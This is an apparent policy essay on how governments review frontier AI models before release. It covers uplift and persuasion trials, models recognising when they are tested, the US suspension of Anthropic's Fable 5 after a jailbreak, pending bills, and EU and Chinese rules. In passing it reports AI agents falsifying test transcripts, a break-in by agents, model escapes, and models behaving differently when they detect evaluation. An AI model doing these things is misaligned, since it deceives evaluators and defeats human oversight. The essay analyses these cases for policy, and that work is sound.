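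### Using such a trial to decide on a release

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, six days before Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. The participants had started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. A drug sponsor would not normally change the drug mid-trial, but keeping the old models would have made the results even more dated. Later models are usually more capable, so evidence of safety may not apply to the next model, though evidence of danger would probably have stayed relevant.

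A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, proposes that developers use quicker tests for each release and that trials be run about twice a year to check whether those tests still predict what people can do. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so it does not suit models with published weights. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, although the co-author expects later trials to be faster.

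The trial also provides little evidence about experts. It is relevant to Anthropic's threshold for helping people with a basic science education, but a team of experienced biologists would ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes. Testing experts would be harder, because they are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for new research. The trial may have underestimated how much AI could help even beginners. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though one might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

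No ethical trial can use an outbreak as its endpoint, so Active Site used harmless laboratory tasks as a surrogate. Surrogates can mislead, as when drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths. Drug investigators can check a surrogate by running a longer trial and counting deaths, but AI researchers can't run a trial that counts outbreaks. Active Site's trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

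Parry and colleagues tried to connect the surrogate to the real danger by asking their forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 0.7 per cent when the forecasters were asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial had found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the estimated risk. These are opinions, and the virologists in the survey had been the least accurate at predicting the trial's results. But asking beforehand at least makes it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome result.

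### Developers' studies and other tests on a screen

Developers have run their own uplift studies, mostly with written tasks rather than laboratory work. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a study in which 100 biology experts and students answered questions about making a biological threat, half of them with GPT-4. The model raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students on a ten-point scale, but neither gain was statistically significant. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

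*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. The studies used different people and scoring, and partly different models, but the gains were much larger on a screen than at the bench:

| What participants did | Without AI | With AI |
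|---|---|---|
| Wrote an acquisition plan (average score, Anthropic) | 25% | 63% |
| Solved biology problems on a computer (accuracy) | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Grew cells in a laboratory (success) | 55% | 69% |
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks (success) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A developer that relied only on written tests might therefore overestimate the danger from beginners. This is safer than underestimating it, but it could lead the developer to block useful biology research for little benefit.

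### Persuasion is easier to test

Some risks, such as persuasion, are better suited to trials. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated.

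The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for them in advance. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and AI by about 21p.

These experiments had advantages over Active Site's trial. Conversations are quick and cheap, so the researchers could collect thousands, and the rating scale recorded small changes that a pass-or-fail endpoint would miss. Persuading someone to donate to a charity is also closer to harmful persuasion than growing cells is to an outbreak. But the researchers could still study only paid volunteers, who may be more attentive than people who come across a chatbot elsewhere.

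They also tested a possible safeguard, which limited the AI to messages of human length sent at human speed. Under these limits, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A regulator could use a trial like this to compare restrictions and to measure how dangerous a model is without them.

A September follow-up made the results look less alarming. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. A regulator that saw only the first results might have overestimated the lasting effect of one conversation, though people may talk to a chatbot every day.

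### When a model can recognise the test

Drug investigators hide who gets the treatment. AI testers may also need to keep the model from detecting that it is being tested, which is becoming harder.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of 746 records from tests and real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI families.

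That experiment measured what models can do when asked. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility that it was being tested in its written reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, it did so in 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model for a similar reason.

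A model may detect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found such detection had limited effects. In one, only five of 25 models had rates of compliance with requests that differed by more than one percentage point between the two situations compared. Anthropic also reported only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8.

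Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give more reason for concern. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers, and found that the bias fell greatly when researchers added a note saying the prompt was a test. Anthropic did the reverse with Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing the internal signals associated with being tested. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse, while most other results changed little, according to a passage from the company's report quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The size of the problem seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so testers can't apply one standard correction to every score.

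Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI found that Astra often considered whether the targets in its supply-chain tests were simulated. If Astra attacked them only because it had correctly concluded they were simulated, the tests overstated the danger. But models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulations before attacking them, so AISI could not dismiss the result.

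One remedy is to make tests more like real use. To simulate internal tasks, OpenAI had Astra continue records of its employees' real work. When another model compared these continuations with the originals, it picked Astra's version as the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, while random guessing would give 50 per cent. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness stated in Astra's reasoning therefore can't explain the improvement, but OpenAI could not exclude cases in which Astra recognised the test without writing it down.

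## The US government's review of new models in 2026

No federal law required AI developers to show new models to the US government before releasing them, either at the start of 2026 or in December. Between those dates, the government tested models by agreement with their developers, set up a voluntary review, and issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after launching them. Members of Congress from both parties also wrote bills that would require some form of review.

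### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing unit, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

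The new agreements allow tests before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may also hand over versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would hide. But CAISI can test only what developers choose to give it, and it cannot delay a release.

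The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) defended the voluntary approach partly because it was unclear what law would let the president impose a compulsory one. It suggested that developers would take part to avoid a public backlash if their models threatened critical systems, and perhaps to head off stricter rules. These incentives are real but weaker than a drug sponsor's, because a sponsor can't sell its drug until the FDA approves it.

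CAISI's capacity also limits the review. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that evaluating a frontier model requires access to the model, up-to-date methods and people with the developers' skills, none of which the government has on its own. She adds that only about five companies build such models, so a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

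### The order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR's briefing *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he reportedly rejected it after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the order Trump signed on 2 June as nearly identical to the draft. But the signed order made one large change, cutting the government's time with a model from 90 days to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

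*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) lets developers ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The government's access therefore comes before even a limited release. Under this arrangement, the government would have had Mythos Preview before Apple, Google and the other launch partners.

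The order gives most of the work to security agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the benchmark, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, has only a consulting role. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

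No rule covers what happens after a bad result. The order prohibits using this part to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer could therefore be told that its model was dangerous and release it the next day without breaching the order.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August, according to The Next Web, but the White House did not publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the benchmarking process and the threshold for coverage are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but an official said that this did not oblige the White House to "broadcast" it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 4 August that officials had gone through the framework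 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others that day. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, but smaller developers still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026).

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since they could leak into training data and some might help attackers. It is harder to justify hiding the threshold that determines which models are covered. The FDA keeps a sponsor's file confidential but publishes the rules it uses to judge it, so a small drug company can read them before spending any money. A small AI developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat similar models alike.

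### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

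Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's review, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Since Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the government had not ordered it to cut off.

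Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, both from export law. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. Neither was written to review the safety of AI models.

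The law firm thinks both uses were new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The military intelligence rule also refers to particular countries, including China and Russia, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

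News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters reports that he cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg's report in News Times says he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if he named the type of risk that the regulation requires but gave no facts about the models. Anthropic also complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details.

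Most of the known facts come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's comparison is specific enough to test, but it comes from the company with the most to lose, and the government gave no comparable account of its evidence.

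The department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed blocked. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of the risks they "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

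In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the suspension is harder to explain, but this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion.

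Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic also agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. The commitments Anthropic lists include early government access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing for joint research. Suspending two models thus secured the government much of the cooperation that its order ten days earlier had left voluntary.

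### How it differed from a clinical hold

The main difference between the order and a clinical hold is that a drug's sponsor gets written reasons based on published grounds and, once it has answered them, a reply by a fixed deadline. The FDA can also act quickly, since it can impose a hold by telephone.

Anthropic could apply for a licence through a government website, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but there were no published criteria for it to meet. The order would last until the department replaced it. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to the department to ask for the licensing criteria and for the technical evaluations behind its decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other models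 had the same abilities and whether the department had followed the public notice process that the law prescribes for emerging technologies.

A hold is an imperfect comparison because it stops a trial, whereas Fable 5 was already on general release. The FDA normally offers a company a hearing before withdrawing approval, which is one reason Makena stayed approved for years after its failed trial. If a drug is an imminent hazard, the US health secretary can suspend approval first and hold the hearing afterwards. This emergency procedure suits AI better because a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, and users may do damage with it before a hearing is finished. But the procedure is fair only if the hearing follows quickly, and the letter gave Anthropic no right to one.

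A regulator would also need a standard for deciding which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify a suspension. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. The companies have not yet said what score should lead to a suspension, but a public scale with a cut-off would at least have given Anthropic and Lutnick a common standard for their dispute.

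### The danger of political misuse

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the administration was singling the company out. Nobody has shown publicly that it was. The department could have answered the suspicion by explaining the threat and the steps that would remove it, but its private letter explained neither.

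In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an FDA for AI would be a mistake. He expects large companies to gain influence over such an agency, and he expects the agency to punish firms that politicians dislike. He thinks the temptation to do so would be stronger than with drugs because AI models produce speech. Yet he thinks the White House's approach, which he calls "a licensing system in disguise", may be worse, because the FDA has to give technical grounds under powers that Congress has defined, while the White House can use whatever legal tool is available.

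Londoño also predicts that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will face retaliation. The Fable 5 case is poor evidence for that, since Anthropic says it worked with the US government, AISI and others to test the model's safeguards before launch. Cooperation seems to have offered Anthropic little protection, so a company might reasonably conclude that the tests are worth less to it than friendly relations with the White House.

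On the day Lutnick partly lifted the order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight. Carpenter and Ezell's point that a veto changes conduct before anyone uses it seems to hold for an improvised veto too. But unlike a drug company, which knows what evidence will satisfy the FDA, an AI developer facing an improvised veto may have to guess what will satisfy the administration.

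A statute can require officials to give written reasons, apply the same test to every developer and let a judge check those reasons against the test, even though it cannot stop an official from wanting to punish a company. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

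### The proposals side by side

The main proposals disagree less about the dangers than about who should test for them and who should be able to stop a release:

| Proposal | Who tests | Main risks | Time limit, and what happens after it | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order (in force) | Government, if the developer agrees | Hacking | Up to 30 days; developer free to release | Nobody |
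| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Hacking, weapons, loss of control | A deadline; developer may then release | Nobody |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | 30 days, plus 30; developer may then release | Government, through conditions set in time |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, with independent audits | Imminent catastrophe | No waiting period | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
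| Senate draft | Still in dispute | Catastrophic risks | Not published | Government, subject to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer and registered outside evaluators | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control | Release allowed unless a court intervenes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to the FDA's process for drugs. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA each covered model, with information about its training, safety tests and planned use, before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. They would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before going ahead. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances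 to replace the government.

The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, works more like a clinical hold. Developers would assess their own models, hire auditors and report incidents, and could release a model without government approval. The Commerce Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A regulator with no test results of its own would find it hard to show that a risk is imminent.

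In September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third bill, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on tests. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power to give the government.

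Few of these proposals would clearly have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. The American AI Security Act applies only from release, and OpenAI's agents were still in testing. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a system shut down after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, but the Secretary could have acted only after learning of the danger and judging it catastrophic.

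### When the reviewer is late

If the NSA misses its 30-day deadline under the American AI Security Act, the developer can release the model, just as a drug company could sell a new drug between 1938 and 1962 if the FDA missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. Whether an incomplete file restarts the 30 days would be important, because a restart would give the NSA more time to block a release, as it gave the FDA more time to block thalidomide when its 60-day deadline restarted.

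The default also makes the review only as strong as the staff behind it. Khan makes this objection to OpenAI's blueprint, which has the same default and gives CAISI no power to block a model even if it finishes on time. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and every review takes 30 days. The average number of models under review at once would be:

5 × 4 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.6

If developers also had to submit updates, and each made one submission a month in total, the average number of models under review at once would rise to about 4.9. Using the 30-day extension every time would double that. Releases also tend to bunch together because companies respond to each other. A small team might cope with two models at once but not with ten, so the definition of a "substantial modification" could determine whether the review is thorough or a formality.

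The opposite default would put the burden of slow reviews on developers and their customers. Sixty days is a long time when OpenAI replaced its best model within about three months this summer. Critics of pre-approval, including Londoño, think a process like the FDA's is too cumbersome for a technology that changes this fast. The June suspension partly supports their worry. Companies that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software had to stop for two weeks, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the suspension. But a developer can train its next model while the government reviews the current one, and a month's delay would be worthwhile if it prevented one serious attack. A fair compromise would set a short deadline that the government could extend once, with written reasons, and would rule out automatic release for models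 above a published danger threshold.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic set out its own framework on 10 June, two days before it received Lutnick's letter. Khan describes it as a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The company has since sent Congress a draft bill that would give the government a narrower power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

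This would protect companies from another private letter, and requiring the government to persuade a judge is probably the strongest safeguard against political misuse in any of the proposals. But it reverses the burden of proof in drug law, because a model could go on sale unless the government showed that it was dangerous. The government may have little evidence either way about a new kind of model, and then the developer would win the case.

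The bill partly makes up for this by having outside evaluators, registered with the department, regularly review each large developer and its models. They would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Baker Botts notes that no AI incident disclosed by the leading developers has yet caused damage on the scale in the bill, so the department would have no past case to point to. That alone doesn't make the threshold too high, because the judge would be assessing a risk rather than damage already done.

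Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body to review AI models. Industry funding need not make a reviewer weak. The FDA also depends on it, but a drug company can't avoid the FDA by refusing to pay. The AI body would need similar legal authority, or its most careless members could leave.

### After the midterm elections

California's and New York's laws, and an Illinois measure cited in OpenAI's blueprint, rely on published safety plans, incident reports and, in some cases, outside audits rather than approval before release. California's law is already in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Several of the federal proposals would override parts of such laws. Khan warns that if Congress does this before CAISI has working tests, the country could lose functioning rules and have nothing usable to replace them for years. Trahan has been rewriting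 the FRONTIER Act to avoid this. Her outline of 19 November would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones.

She may have to proceed without her co-author, Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, which also include more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. No bill text had appeared by late November.

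The elections on 3 November changed all of these bills' chances of passing. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Lieu, who will join the House leadership in January, wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before then and is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go much further, pausing advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to oversee it.

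Thune and Cruz will lose the majority that let them set the Senate's agenda, so their draft may not survive in its present form. Democrats can't pass a law alone either. In the Senate they are four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and they are well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. Trump has signed an order that expressly avoids compulsory licensing, but his administration has also taken a model off the market without a licensing requirement. To sign a bill, he would have to accept limits on that power as well as on the companies.

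## Compulsory safety files in the European Union and China

While Congress debates whether developers should have to show the government their new AI models, European and Chinese law already requires some developers to submit a safety file around the time of release. In the European Union (EU), the developer can release the model without waiting for a response. In China, a company must get clearance before offering a chatbot to the public, but the official tests mostly check for forbidden or offensive answers.

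### Which models the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the heaviest apply to models "with systemic risk". These are, roughly, models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and whose effects could spread across the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of that amount, so it would have fallen below even this lower threshold, although the European Commission can add a model by its own decision.

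A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing well ahead, so the notice should often arrive while the model is still in training. The developer doesn't need permission to continue.

The Act then requires the developer, in general terms, to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They wrote that part for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. The Commission would then receive far more files, many of them about models well behind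 the frontier.

### The framework and the model report

A developer that signs the Code has to write a safety framework, like those Anthropic and OpenAI already had. The developer must define measurable capability levels for each main risk and forecast when one of its models will pass the highest level reached so far. Every framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale hacking, and harmful manipulation.

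The framework must be final within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. Once the framework is final, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days, so it could receive a new developer's framework only a week before the model's release.

The developer also writes a model report, which must include:

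- a description of the model, its training and its different versions, with the instructions that are meant to govern its behaviour;
- the developer's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all test results that bear on the main risks, with an explanation of how the developer ran and scored each test;
- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
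- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports by outside evaluators; and
- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The reasons and conditions amount to a short safety case, which the AI Office can hold the developer to if the model later behaves unexpectedly. The account of the tests is less useful for this because the developer can write it after seeing the results.

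Five examples per test are also very few. In the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, agents falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. At that rate, the chance that five random transcripts would include a falsified one is:

1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30

A reviewer would need 42 transcripts for a 95 per cent chance. The AI Office can ask for more, and developers must provide, without being asked, any that are important for understanding a risk, but someone first has to suspect a problem.

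The report is due by the time the developer puts the model on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report with the main reasons and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. So the public could have the model for three weeks before the office sees the full test results.

Neither document needs the Commission's approval. The Code allows a developer to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but the developer decides whether they are. A developer can also use a model internally before its report is due. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

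### Outside testers and companies that don't sign

Signers of the Code generally have to bring in qualified evaluators who don't depend on them for money or management. They can skip this if they search and find nobody suitable, or if the model is about as safe as an earlier "reference" model. A reference model must have gone through the full assessment itself or have been on the market before the Code came out. Requiring the full assessment helps prevent the gradual drift that the Ada Lovelace Institute described in medical devices. Accepting older models is a weaker safeguard, because they may not have been tested to the same standard.

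After release, developers must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This is a clear improvement on METR's confidentiality agreement with OpenAI.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code went far beyond what the industry was already doing. The European Commission says most of the developers concerned have signed it, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* says they must show compliance by other means, and that signers benefit from more trust.

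### What the Commission can do now

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

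The EU can therefore remove a dangerous model from the market but can't stop it from going on sale. American drug law worked in much the same way between 1906 and 1938, except that it didn't require drug makers to run tests.

The Commission soon used its power to demand information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They are a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* cautions that the requests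 are not findings, so receiving one is little evidence of how a company has behaved.

Otherwise, the Commission prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Like the FDA's meetings with sponsors, these can fix problems faster than an order would. But an FDA reviewer can tell a sponsor that its drug will not be approved without another study, while the AI Office has to rely on the threat of action after release.

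The AI Office also has a small staff. Forty of its 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's drafters wanted 100 in the safety unit alone, and a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Understaffing does less immediate harm here than in a system where a regulator's silence counts as consent, because the office isn't expected to rule on models before release. But it makes reports more likely to go unread.

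Another limit is that the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents start only when a developer learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI learned this only after the attack was over. A developer then has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The escapes in May and June would probably have counted as near misses, which developers must track but don't have to report by a fixed date. The Act also exempts models used only for research before release, so it may not have covered the model behind most of the attack, though some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

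### Clearance before launch in China

China's rules on generative AI grew out of its rules on online content. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of China's AI rules, explains that companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the authorities since March 2022. They must also carry out a security assessment. The interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, extended both duties to chatbots, image generators and other services with the same potential influence. The measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

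In practice, "filing" in China works as permission. Baidu let invited users try its chatbot, Ernie Bot, from March 2023. It opened the service to everyone only on 31 August, when the authorities cleared a first group of companies.

A provider applies through its local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provider submits its security assessment and supporting documents, including its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials can also try the service themselves. The 2023 measures set no deadline for a decision. One AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that it had failed the first time without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months.

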